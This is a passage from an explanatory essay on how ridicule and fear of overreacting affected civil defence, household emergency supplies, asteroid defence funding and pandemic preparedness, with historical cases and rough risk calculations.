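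The Hard Rock exercise is the best British example of campaigners stopping a preparation, but they succeeded because councils could refuse to take part. The government responded in 1983 with regulations that obliged councils to plan and to join exercises. It also gave them more money for civil defence, which was therefore better funded after the mockery than before it. The source for the funding is *Civil Defence in the 1980s*, a history by Subterranea Britannica, a group of enthusiasts for underground sites who call the criticism of the booklet "largely uninformed".

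### Where shelters were ordinary

Swiss law has required shelters in new buildings since the 1960s, although owners of small buildings now usually pay a fee towards public shelters instead. Switzerland has about nine million shelter places, roughly one for each resident. Finland's shelters have room for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people, and Helsinki uses some of its shelters as swimming pools and sports halls. Sweden has about seven million places, but it stopped requiring new shelters in the early 2000s, when war seemed unlikely.

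Swiss families with a concrete shelter in the cellar seem to face no stigma for it. The lack of stigma probably helps, but the law may well have produced it. When every new block of flats has a shelter, neighbours can't infer anything about an owner's fears from it, just as they can infer little from a cellar full of supplies in a devout Latter-day Saint household.

Swiss law also made owners pay for shelters as part of the price of a building, so the programme grew with the housing stock and did not depend on a large yearly vote. American officials had to ask Congress for the money every year, and the 1950 law left most of the responsibility with states and cities. A national American shelter programme would have cost $20 to $30 billion, roughly 95 to 145 times Kennedy's civil defence budget for 1962.

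Neutrality weakened two of the critics' arguments. Nobody could plausibly accuse Switzerland of building shelters so that it could risk a nuclear war, because it had no nuclear weapons. It could also hope that most bombs would land elsewhere, so that the main danger would be fallout, which a cellar could help protect against. But a country didn't have to be neutral to build shelters. Norway, a founding member of NATO, required them in larger new buildings until 1998 and still has shelter places for nearly half its people. High trust in government may have helped in all four countries, though its effect is hard to separate from those of the other things they have in common.

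Civil defence was also mocked in Switzerland. In 1969 the government sent every household a red civil defence handbook that portrayed left-wing intellectuals and pacifists as possible tools of an enemy. Critics derided it, some people sent it back, and a group of writers left the national writers' association because its president had produced the French version. Shelter building continued, and scorn for the government's propaganda evidently did little harm to a programme that already had a legal basis and steady funding.

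### Three days of food

European governments are again advising households on how to prepare. Sweden first sent out a booklet, *If War Comes*, in 1943, and posted new versions to households in 2018 and 2024. Driscoll (2026) says in *Action stations*, a comment for the British think tank Institute for Government, that Swedes have read the latest version and that storing food is not unusual there. He relies partly on conversations with friends.

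In August 2016 the German government advised people to keep enough food for ten days and water for five. Opposition politicians accused it of spreading alarm, and many people posted pictures of hamsters on social media, because the German word for panic buying is *Hamsterkauf*. The government kept the advice. Nobody seems to have measured whether the jokes put people off following it.

The European Union chose a shorter period on 26 March 2025, when it asked its citizens to store enough supplies for 72 hours. Realfonzo (2025) reported in *Everyone should have 72 hours worth of 'war supplies', EU warns citizens* that the aim was to give people peace of mind. Hadja Lahbib, the commissioner responsible, made a cheerful video in the style of an online influencer, unpacking a handbag containing a torch, cards and a tin of food. Many viewers made fun of it, but they were largely mocking the video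 rather than the request. Three days of food is a modest amount to ask people to store, and it would be useful in a power cut even if war never comes.

In November 2026 the Commission published guidelines that kept the 72-hour advice and added preparedness lessons for young children, to be taught "without creating fear or anxiety", according to EUbusiness' *EU issues guidelines on how Europeans can prepare for a crisis* (2026). The guidelines are not binding. The Commission also proposed a yearly EU Preparedness Day from October 2027, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposes annual preparedness day to ready citizens for future crises* (2026) reports. Euronews' *Europe wants households ready for crises. What if you can't prepare?* (2026) cites a University of Latvia survey in which only 8% felt prepared. Its headline also points to people who can't prepare, a problem that less ridicule of prepping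 would not solve.

Britain launched a campaign called Be Ready on 22 October 2026. It too recommends three days of supplies, but the announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), cites storms and wildfires and does not mention war. Driscoll suggests why officials might be so careful. When the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, warned in March that the Iran war would raise energy bills and urged people to act before winter, many scoffed. She soon began telling people not to panic instead, for fear of seeming to nanny them or starting a rush to the shops. People also rolled their eyes at a wildfire alert sent to phones in August.

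Yet critics attacked Be Ready for doing too little, according to PoliticsHome's *Government Criticised Over 'Lacklustre' National Resilience Campaign Launch* (2026). The Conservatives had already been working on a plan to send an emergency pamphlet to every home, according to PoliticsHome's *Tories Draw Up Plans To Give Every Household Civilian Emergency Pamphlet* (2026). Forty years earlier Briggs would probably have satirised such a pamphlet, but now, with a war in Ukraine and a boom in private prepping across the Atlantic, a British opposition party thinks it can win votes by proposing one.

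### How much the mockery mattered

Ridicule was at most a minor cause of the weakness of American and British civil defence. The timing doesn't fit a larger role. Congress refused 90% of the money at the start, Wilson's government disbanded the Corps to save money, and spending rose in both countries during the 1980s, when the satire was sharpest. American budgets followed international crises and presidential interest much more closely than ridicule. Cost alone would probably have prevented a national shelter programme, and the hydrogen bomb gave people in cities good reason to doubt that shelters would save them.

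Mockery had more influence over what officials were willing to say and rehearse in public. FEMA changed its style, Californian planners removed the pages on nuclear war, and British ministers began talking about the weather instead of war. These changes would lead to deaths only if a war came, but they affected public information, which was cheap and, on Tirana's estimate, the most useful thing American civil defence had to offer. Officials brought some of the mockery on themselves. Jones could have said that a covered trench would save many people from fallout but nobody from a direct hit, which would have been much harder to mock.

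## How did asteroid defence become respectable?

Planetary defence means finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and developing ways to deflect them. Thirty-five years ago comedians joked about it, but NASA now spends about $300 million a year on it. The jokes had mostly faded by the end of the 1990s, yet the budget stayed below $4 million a year for another decade, so the end of the ridicule can't fully explain the growth in spending.

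### The giggle factor

A few scientists described the danger long before anyone acted on it. The Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote in 1941 about an asteroid a few miles wide hitting Earth, and in the late 1960s an engineering class at MIT worked out how to stop one. Neither had any effect on policy. Researchers who took up the subject in the 1980s and early 1990s remember a "giggle factor", meaning people found the idea too silly to discuss. The astronomer Clark Chapman was one of them, and his *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) is a participant's account written soon after the events.

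When Vice President Dan Quayle told a meeting of aerospace engineers in 1990 that he was concerned about impacts, columnists and comedians made fun of him. He was reportedly angry with the aide who had arranged the speech. But Quayle was already a favourite target, and a more admired politician might not have been mocked. In 1992 the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!"

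Scientists could be unwelcoming too. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a talk on the present-day danger by Chapman and David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, but later let them present a poster. *Science* later declined to send the pair's main paper to reviewers, and *Nature* published it in 1994. Neither rejection is clear evidence of ridicule, because the organisers said they feared that talk of a modern catastrophe would distort the debate about the dinosaurs, and leading journals reject many papers without review.

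In 1981 NASA held a workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, on asteroid impacts, but its 90-page draft report was never published. Some people thought NASA had buried the report because it discussed using nuclear explosives against asteroids. Chapman interviewed several of those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work to finish it.

The public seems to have been less mocking than the columnists. When the psychologist Paul Slovic polled people around the start of 1993, only 25% had heard of the danger from asteroids. Respondents were fairly respectful of what scientists told them about it, but wary of plans to counter it, especially military ones.

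### From dinosaurs to telescopes

The main scientific change came in 1980, when Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid about six miles wide had hit Earth and killed the dinosaurs. They had found unusual amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, in a layer of Italian rock 65 million years old. In 1991 geologists identified a huge buried crater in Mexico as the impact site, which persuaded most of the remaining doubters outside palaeontology.

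Asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs could still hit Earth, but Congress took an interest only after a small asteroid, later named Asclepius, passed by in 1989. NASA exaggerated how close it had come, and newspapers around the world reported a near miss. In 1990 a House committee told NASA to study how to find and deflect asteroids. The committee reasoned that a collision was very unlikely, but its consequences would be so large that it was "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat".

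Morrison chaired the detection study, the Spaceguard Survey, which reported in 1992. It proposed six telescopes, costing $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Within 25 years, they would find 90% of the asteroids wider than 1 km near Earth's orbit. NASA printed few copies of the report and issued no press release. Chapman partly blames the giggle factor, but he also says that Wesley Huntress, who ran NASA's planetary exploration, thought the search would compete with the basic science he preferred. That concern would have kept the budget small even without the ridicule.

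### An individual's risk

In their 1994 paper, Chapman and Morrison estimated the danger by multiplying how often impacts of each size happen by the share of humanity each would kill. An asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs could kill everyone, but such impacts happen about once in 100 million years, so they add about 1 in 100 million to a person's yearly risk of death.

Smaller asteroids turn out to be more dangerous. One about 2 km wide could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide, and Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, estimates that an impact on this scale happens once or twice in a million years. Suppose it happens twice and kills a quarter of humanity each time:

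2/1,000,000 × 1/4 = 1 in 2 million per year

If an impact that kills a quarter of humanity happens once every 500,000 years on average, a person's risk of dying in one is about 1 in 2 million a year. That is 50 times the risk from an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. If each impact killed half of humanity instead, the risk would be 1 in a million a year, which is Morrison's rough figure for the danger. Over 65 years, these risks come to about 1 in 31,000 and 1 in 15,000. Chapman and Morrison estimated the lifetime risk at 1 in 20,000, about the same as an American's risk of dying in an air crash.

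The estimate was very rough, ranging from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 250,000, largely because nobody knew how big an impact would have to be to wreck the climate. The comparison with air crashes can also mislead, because aircraft kill some people every year, whereas large impacts would kill nobody for hundreds of thousands of years and then perhaps billions at once.

Astronomers could lower this risk by finding asteroids and calculating their orbits. Any given asteroid either will or won't hit Earth in the next century, and nearly all won't. The 1 in a million is an average over asteroids whose orbits nobody has calculated. Each time astronomers find one and show that it will miss, they can subtract its share of the risk. If they find 90% of the large asteroids and all of those will miss, the asteroid risk falls to a tenth of the original figure, or 1 in 10 million. Comets are harder to find in advance.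 Chapman (2003), in *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, attributes perhaps 10% of the total hazard to them, in which case the overall risk falls to about a fifth of its original level (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19).

By early 2004 the search had found nearly 60% of the estimated 1,100 asteroids wider than 1 km, and probably every one wider than 5 km. By 2011 it had found more than 90% of those wider than 1 km. None of those found was on course to hit Earth. The search largely avoids the preparedness paradox because it produces a growing list of named asteroids that people no longer need to worry about.

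The search was also cheap, at about $3 million a year. Morrison reports that the undiscovered 10% would still represent about 100 deaths a year on average, which implies about 900 for the other 90%. Even if deflection worked only one time in ten, the search would save an expected 90 lives a year, at about $33,000 each. American civil defence cost a similar amount per life saved, so value for money alone doesn't explain why only the asteroid search prospered. But the search's total cost was tiny, and nobody has to pay for a deflection unless the telescopes find something to deflect, whereas shelters have to be built before anyone knows whether there will be a war.

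### Weapons and science fiction

The second study that Congress had ordered, on deflection, did more harm to the subject's reputation. It led to a meeting in early 1992 at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, attended with his protégé Lowell Wood. Both had promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" plan to shoot down missiles, which was losing its purpose as the Cold War ended. Many speakers proposed using the plan's technology against small asteroids, but astronomers objected that these burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Other proposals involved antimatter, and Teller wanted to practise by deflecting an asteroid with a bomb. Journalists grew more suspicious because the organisers kept them out.

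Much of the mockery that followed came from distrust of the proponents' motives. Critics thought weapons scientists wanted a new enemy and astronomers wanted new telescopes. Carl Sagan, the best-known astronomer in the country, took the danger from asteroids seriously but worried that anyone able to steer one away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Critics of civil defence had likewise feared that protection would make the catastrophe more likely.

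Felicity Mellor, a scholar of science communication, developed the criticism in a 2007 article in *Social Studies of Science*. She argued that astronomers had come to see asteroids through stories of technological rescue, in which a weapon saves the world from a threat. Mellor thought these stories drew astronomers, despite their misgivings, towards people who wanted to put weapons in space. Her view has some support. Spaceguard takes its name from an Arthur C. Clarke novel, and astronomers and weapons scientists kept meeting for years.

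Chapman wrote his history nine years before Mellor's article, but it contains much of the astronomers' defence. He and Morrison argued against the weapons scientists at Los Alamos, and Chapman had his name removed from the report. The evidence for impacts comes from craters, moon rocks and orbits, and does not depend on fiction about impacts. The military also contributed telescopes, which were more useful than bombs. By mid-1998 a search using Air Force telescopes was making more than half of the world's discoveries of near-Earth objects. Mellor's argument is better at explaining why people discussed nuclear weapons so early than at casting doubt on the danger. NASA eventually paid for telescopes and a spacecraft without explosives.

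### Jupiter and Hollywood

In July 1994, fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter over a week and left black spots as large as Earth, which amateurs could see with small telescopes. The collisions made it hard to dismiss impacts as purely theoretical. Before the week was over, Congress had asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous objects.

Shoemaker's committee, formed after a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, reported in 1995 that a ten-year search would cost about $60 million, far less than the 1992 plan. NASA forwarded the report to Congress but recommended against starting the search because money was short. By then Republicans had taken control of the House, and the staff member who had championed the subject had left. Congress held no hearings, and very little money followed.

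In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km within ten years. There was a false alarm in March that year, and at a House hearing in May members of both parties criticised NASA for doing too little. Two hit films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, also came out that year. NASA had already put the goal in its strategic plan, so the films can't have inspired it, but the publicity probably made it harder to neglect. NASA promised to roughly double its spending on the search, from between $1.4 million and $1.8 million a year. Chapman thought the goal needed about twice what NASA promised.

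### False alarms in public

The March alarm concerned 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide. On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid observations, announced that it would pass very close to Earth in 2028 and that a collision was possible. The story made front pages around the world. Other astronomers calculated that the existing observations already ruled out a collision, and photographs from 1990 confirmed this the next day. One reporter suspected Marsden of staging the alarm to promote a film, though Chapman calls this unfounded.

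Chapman thought the mistake had damaged confidence in astronomers, but he gives no measurements, and Congress responded by demanding a better search for asteroids. The mistake lasted one day, and nobody evacuated or spent public money because of it, so the public had little to resent. Even so, the International Astronomical Union began offering to check alarming calculations within 72 hours, before anyone announced them.

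In 1999 astronomers also adopted the Torino scale, which the planetary scientist Richard Binzel had devised to show the public how seriously to take a newly found object. It rates each object from 0 to 10, based on the probability that it will hit Earth and the energy it would release.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no chance of a collision, or the object is too small to do damage |
| 1 | A routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely |
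| 2–4 | Deserves astronomers' attention; 3 and 4 mean at least a 1% chance of local or regional destruction |
| 5–7 | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global devastation |
| 8–10 | A certain collision with local, regional or global effects |

The levels don't rank threats by expected losses. An asteroid certain to hit an empty stretch of coast scores 8, while one with a real but uncertain chance of causing a global catastrophe scores 6, even though the second has a far higher expected death toll. The scale is a guide to how much attention people should give an object, but governments can't use it to decide how much to spend. Astronomers softened its wording in 2005 because the original had described even level 1 objects as "meriting careful monitoring".

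The biggest test of these arrangements was 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that a telescope in Chile found in December 2024. On 27 January 2025 its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, and the asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). In February the chance rose above 3%, then fell almost to zero.

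When astronomers track a harmless asteroid that will pass close to Earth, the estimated chance of a hit usually rises and then collapses. Suppose early observations leave a line of equally likely positions 100 Earth diameters long, with Earth somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 33 diameters and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. Further observations usually leave Earth off the line, and the chance falls to zero. Of every 100 asteroids that reach 3%, about 97 should miss, so a miss doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

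For a year, the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. NASA (2026) ruled that out in March 2026, using James Webb Space Telescope observations from February. The asteroid should pass about 22,900 km from the Moon and can't hit Earth in the next 100 years, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

People seem to forgive false alarms more readily than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, as the research on tornado warnings also found. It also helped that astronomers published a probability from the start, asked nothing of the public, and could explain within weeks exactly why the danger had gone.

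### A real impact and a test

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for the search. The case for finding these smaller asteroids was weaker than for larger ones. Morrison reports an estimate that asteroids less than 1 km wide kill a few dozen people a year on average by hitting land, about a hundredth of the toll from larger ones before the survey. The smaller asteroids are also much harder to find.

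On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The flash drew people to their windows, and the blast arrived a minute or two later and broke the glass. About 1,500 people sought treatment. Yulia Karbysheva, a schoolteacher, had told her 44 pupils to duck and cover under their desks. None of them was hurt, but she was badly cut.

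NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. On 26 September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one. Each orbit had taken Dimorphos nearly 12 hours, and the impact shortened that by about 33 minutes. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success.

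A small push can make an asteroid miss Earth if it comes early enough. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second moves it roughly 9,000 km in ten years, including the effect of the change in its orbit, which is more than Earth's radius. DART showed that engineers could deliver such a push to a small asteroid, but a much larger one, or one found a year before impact, would be harder to deflect.

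### What brought the money

*How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) lists NASA's spending by year. The table below adds figures from Chapman and Morrison for the early years, and from Popular Science and NASA for later ones. Years from 2008 on are fiscal years, which begin in October of the previous year.

| Event | Before ($ million a year) | After ($ million a year) |
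|---|---|---|
| XF11, the films and the 1 km goal, 1998 | 1.4–1.8 | about 3 |
| The 140-metre law, 2005 | about 3 | 3.3 (2008) |
| Plan to send astronauts to an asteroid, 2010 | 5.8 (2010) | 20.4 (2012) |
| Chelyabinsk, February 2013 | 20.5 (2013) | 40.5 (2014) |
| Planetary defence office, January 2016 | 50 (2016) | 60 (2017) |
| DART becomes a full NASA mission, 2019 | 76 (2018) | 157 (2019) |
| DART hits Dimorphos, September 2022 | about 150 (2022) | 296.7 (2024) |

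The asteroid defence budget doubled after the Chelyabinsk explosion, but Dreier points out that the White House had settled its request for $40 million beforehand. The budget didn't grow the following year. The planetary defence office brought little new money either, since nearly all of the 2017 increase went to the DART mission.

Dreier thinks the money came when asteroids became useful to people with other aims. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and chose an asteroid as the destination instead, so NASA needed to find suitable asteroids. The 2014 funding increase accompanied a plan to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. Congress began paying for DART before NASA had formally proposed it, probably because a laboratory in Maryland was about to run out of planetary missions to build.

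This is an inference from timing, although NASA's budget requests did cite the astronaut missions as a reason for the search. Dreier works for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for planetary defence and might have preferred to credit campaigners. The 2005 law also deserves some credit. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG*, a report on a 2014 audit, attributes the growth since 2009 partly to that law and partly to the plan to tow an asteroid. The law received almost no funding for five years, but it gave officials a legal duty to cite when a chance for funding came.

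Most of the recent money goes to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect heat from asteroids that are too dark, or appear too close to the Sun, for ground-based telescopes to see. It accounted for $255.7 million of the $296.7 million spent in 2024. It will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026). GAO's *NASA* (2026), an audit published in July, found that the project was within its planned cost and schedule but was short of reserves and had faulty detectors and delays at a test facility. In October NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade was ready.

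NEO Surveyor costs about 85 times as much per year as the original survey did, and it addresses a smaller danger. It may still be worthwhile, because a 140-metre asteroid could destroy a city and the catalogue will last for decades. But spending hasn't followed the size of the risk, since it rose most steeply after astronomers had removed most of the danger.

New evidence made asteroid defence scientifically respectable, and vivid events led to hearings, studies and laws. The first survey got started because it was cheap, and larger sums came when planetary defence served existing plans. Less ridicule was not enough to secure that money, but it may have been necessary, since a White House that feared being ridiculed as Quayle was would probably not have chosen an asteroid as the next destination for astronauts.

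Respectability may also have later protected planetary defence's funding. In 2017 the government cancelled the plan to tow an asteroid, but planetary defence kept growing. In 2025 the White House proposed spending about a third less on planetary science than in 2024, but slightly more on planetary defence, according to NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). Congress then gave NEO Surveyor $300 million, $33.7 million more than the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* calls planetary defence one of the few issues with strong support from both parties.

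## How did fear of overreacting affect pandemic preparedness?

The false alarm over the asteroid 1997 XF11 did the public almost no harm. A false alarm about a pandemic does much more, because governments have to order vaccines and masks before they know how bad the disease will be, and a vaccine given to millions of healthy people may injure a few of them. Health officials in several countries faced fierce criticism after two such alarms, in 1976 and 2009. Some people think the memory of that criticism made governments slow to act in early 2020. The best evidence for this comes from France, but even there other causes mattered at least as much.

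### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified a swine flu virus similar to the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed perhaps 50 million people. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that more than 200 recruits had caught the virus from one another and that people under 50 had no antibodies against it. Sencer directed the CDC at the time and Millar helped him run the response, so they were defending their own work.

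Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the year's supply and would normally have slaughtered the roosters, halting production for months. In March Sencer recommended making enough vaccine for the whole country and offering it to everyone. He argued that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed, and Congress provided $137 million.

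No epidemic came. The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn, and some developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. Officials halted the programme on 16 December. Later studies estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. An Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 2003 that the evidence favoured a causal link, though Sencer and Millar still doubted in 2006 that the vaccine was the cause. Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, dismissed Sencer in February 1977.

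Califano also asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to study what had gone wrong. In the study's chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) accepted that the government had to respond in some way. Their main objection was that Sencer had combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to start production at once, but nobody had to inject the vaccine until the virus reappeared. The government could have stored the vaccine and announced that vaccination would begin after a second outbreak of a certain size.

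Sencer and Millar replied that influenza might have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. But sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months. Officials also had more evidence by October. Richard Krause, who ran the government's infectious disease institute and had supported the programme, recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) that officials watched the southern hemisphere's winter closely and heard of only scattered cases, all among farmers in the American Midwest.

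Sencer and his superior were proud of refusing to give a probability for a pandemic. A rough calculation shows why they needed one. Suppose a pandemic would have killed about 70,000 Americans, as the 1957 pandemic did, and vaccination would have prevented half the deaths. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, the programme would save an expected 700 lives. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of dying from the side effect at about one in two million, so vaccinating all 200 million Americans would kill about 100 people. The programme was worth it at 2%, but below about 0.3% the vaccine would be expected to kill more people than it saved. Nobody knew about the side effect in March, but one adviser had asked Sencer what evidence would make him change course, and an answer would have given officials a reason to stop in the summer.

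### Did 1976 make officials more timid?

Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that when the CDC next proposed something new, people would accuse it of crying wolf. In 2009, Fineberg still believed that public health had lost credibility, according to *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), a summary of an interview with him. Evidence that officials decided anything differently as a result is harder to find.

The response to AIDS is the most obvious possible example of fear of overreacting causing delay. Krause recalls that critics blamed him for acting too fast on swine flu and then too slowly on AIDS, but he doesn't say that one led to the other. Delay also had other possible causes, since the Reagan administration was trying to cut health spending and many politicians had little sympathy for the gay men who made up most of the early patients. The CDC published the first report of the disease in June 1981,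 soon after doctors told it about the cases. When another new swine flu appeared in 2009, the United States again ordered vaccine for most of its people and vaccinated about 80 million of them.

### The pandemic of 2009

The 2009 virus, a strain of H1N1 influenza, was discovered in Mexico and the United States in April. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued an international alert that month and declared a pandemic on 11 June. Most patients recovered without going to hospital, and by the following year many Europeans thought their governments had wasted a lot of money.

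The British politician Paul Flynn led an inquiry for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. In the resulting resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), members of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly said that WHO had "vastly overestimated" the danger. Members complained of wasted money and unjustified fear, and suspected that drug companies had influenced the decisions. They also worried that people would stop trusting health agencies, which could be disastrous if the next pandemic was worse.

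Harvey Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 programme, chaired the independent committee that reviewed WHO's conduct. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011) reports that the committee saw internal documents and found no sign of commercial influence. WHO had put off declaring a pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. The committee also argued that critics should judge officials by what they knew when they had to order vaccine. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals in spring 2009, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died.

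The committee did think WHO was partly to blame for the suspicion. One of its web pages had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on how far a disease had spread. Staff changed the wording without explanation, so it looked as if they had loosened the definition. WHO also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over, and some of them had declared possible conflicts of interest.

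Later estimates of the death toll support critics' claim that the 2009 pandemic was far milder than officials had feared, but not the claim that WHO had exaggerated the danger of a harmless virus. CDC (2012) reported that the virus killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year. *Global mortality estimates for the 2009 influenza pandemic from the GLaMOR project* (2013) counted only respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009 and estimated 123,000 to 203,000, about ten times the number that laboratories had confirmed. It also estimated that an average flu season before the pandemic killed 148,000 to 249,000 people, so the pandemic's total was not unusual. But people under 65 made up 62% to 85% of the pandemic deaths, compared with 19% in an ordinary season. That implies at least 76,000 deaths in this age group, compared with 28,000 to 47,000 in an ordinary season.

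### Ebola and the masks

WHO drew sharp criticism for its early response to H1N1 in 2009 and to Ebola in West Africa in 2014 (Medical Xpress, 2020). In the Ebola outbreak, critics said it had acted too late. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August 2014, two months after its staff had raised the possibility (Cheng and Satter, *Emails*, Associated Press, 2015). By then there were nearly 1,800 cases, and the epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. According to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, WHO delayed because it was "smarting" from being accused of alarmism over H1N1.

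When WHO delayed declaring an international emergency over Ebola in 2014, officials gave reasons other than fear of overreacting. One warned in an internal note in June that the affected countries might see a declaration as a "hostile act" and stop cooperating, and another feared it would damage their economies. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had ended after a few hundred cases at most, and Guinea's health minister was reporting progress. WHO's members had also halved its budget for outbreaks and crises. WHO did declare an international emergency over polio that May, which suggests it was still willing to use the power. Criticism of its response to the 2009 flu pandemic may have made it more cautious about Ebola, but the other reasons are enough to explain the delay.

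The French case is stronger, because a minister described the effect. Roselyne Bachelot, health minister in 2009, ordered enough vaccine for 42 million people, but fewer than six million accepted it. The epidemic killed 342 people in France, and critics accused her of squandering €1 billion. The Irish Times' *France pays a high price for ignoring those who predicted a pandemic* reports that she later told *Le Monde* she had found herself without a single supporter, and that afterwards politicians thought it "riskier to do too much than too little". The article exaggerates when it says the affair destroyed her career, since she stayed in the cabinet until 2012 and returned as culture minister in July 2020.

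France then let its mask stock run down. The French Senate's *Santé publique* (2020), which draws on health ministry records, found that the state's stock of FFP2 masks, which filter the air the wearer breathes in, fell from 700 million in 2011 to 700,000 in 2016. Officials justified this with expert advice from 2011 and a 2013 policy that made employers responsible for protecting their own staff. Neither document recommended abandoning the state's stock, and nobody checked whether hospitals were buying masks themselves. The timing fits Bachelot's account, but hospitals were also under orders to save money after the financial crisis.

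The stock of simpler surgical masks lasted longer. It was still 754 million at the end of 2017, eight years after the alarm, but fell to 100 million by the end of 2019. Most of the masks had failed a new quality standard, but in 2018 the director general of health ordered only 50 million replacements, with another 50 million if the budget allowed. The senators blamed the shortage directly on that decision.

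Fear of looking alarmist is a poor explanation for France's failure to rebuild its mask stock. The director general, Jérôme Salomon, had warned Emmanuel Macron in 2016 that France was not ready for a disaster that would overwhelm it, and once had a poster in his office reading "We are all gonna die". A former head of the national public health agency told a parliamentary inquiry that many of those involved didn't believe masks were useful for the general public, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ex-patron de Santé publique France déplore que des décideurs n'aient pas cru*. Whatever the reason, it was a bad financial decision. The senators calculated that rebuilding the stock to a billion masks in 2018 would have cost €27 million, compared with €450 million during the crisis. On those prices alone, the purchase made sense if the chance of needing the masks before they expired was above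 6%.

Evidence from other countries is more anecdotal. The New York Times' *Europe said it was pandemic-ready. Pride was its downfall* describes European leaders who cut their stockpiles after 2009 and faulted experts for overreacting. Evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) includes an account of tension in early 2020 between Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, who wanted to move faster, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer. According to the account, Whitty had been in government in 2009, when officials planned for up to 65,000 deaths, fewer than 300 people died, and critics unfairly attacked the chief medical officer of the day for overreacting. The account misnames that officer, and the link between this episode and Whitty's caution is the writer's inference.

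### January and February 2020

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat group that seven people from a local market had an illness like SARS, the coronavirus disease that had killed nearly 800 people in 2003. On 3 January police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. He went back to work, caught the virus and died on 7 February. In March the authorities withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family. Police and state television had publicised action against eight supposed rumour-mongers in Wuhan, which presumably discouraged other doctors from speaking. State censorship of this kind can suppress a warning even if nobody finds the warning ridiculous.

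People outside China were freer to speak, but many experts and journalists worried more about panic than about the virus. On 23 January, the day Wuhan went into lockdown, the editor of *The Lancet* accused the media of "escalating anxiety" and said the virus seemed only moderately transmissible. This account comes from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Response to Sunday Times Insight article* (2020), which defended the British government's own slowness. Over the following days, American news sites ran articles telling readers to worry about ordinary flu instead. Flu was the greater risk to Americans that week, but cases of the new virus were doubling every few days, so the comparison was no guide to the risk ahead.

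On 13 February, when the United States had about 15 known cases, the technology site Recode reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had put up a sign asking visitors not to shake hands. The headline described the industry as "terrified", and the article treated the sign as a quirk of a nervous Silicon Valley. Critics later cited the article as the classic example of the press mocking people who turned out to be right. However, its tone was more amused than cruel, and there is no evidence that it led anyone to abandon the precaution.

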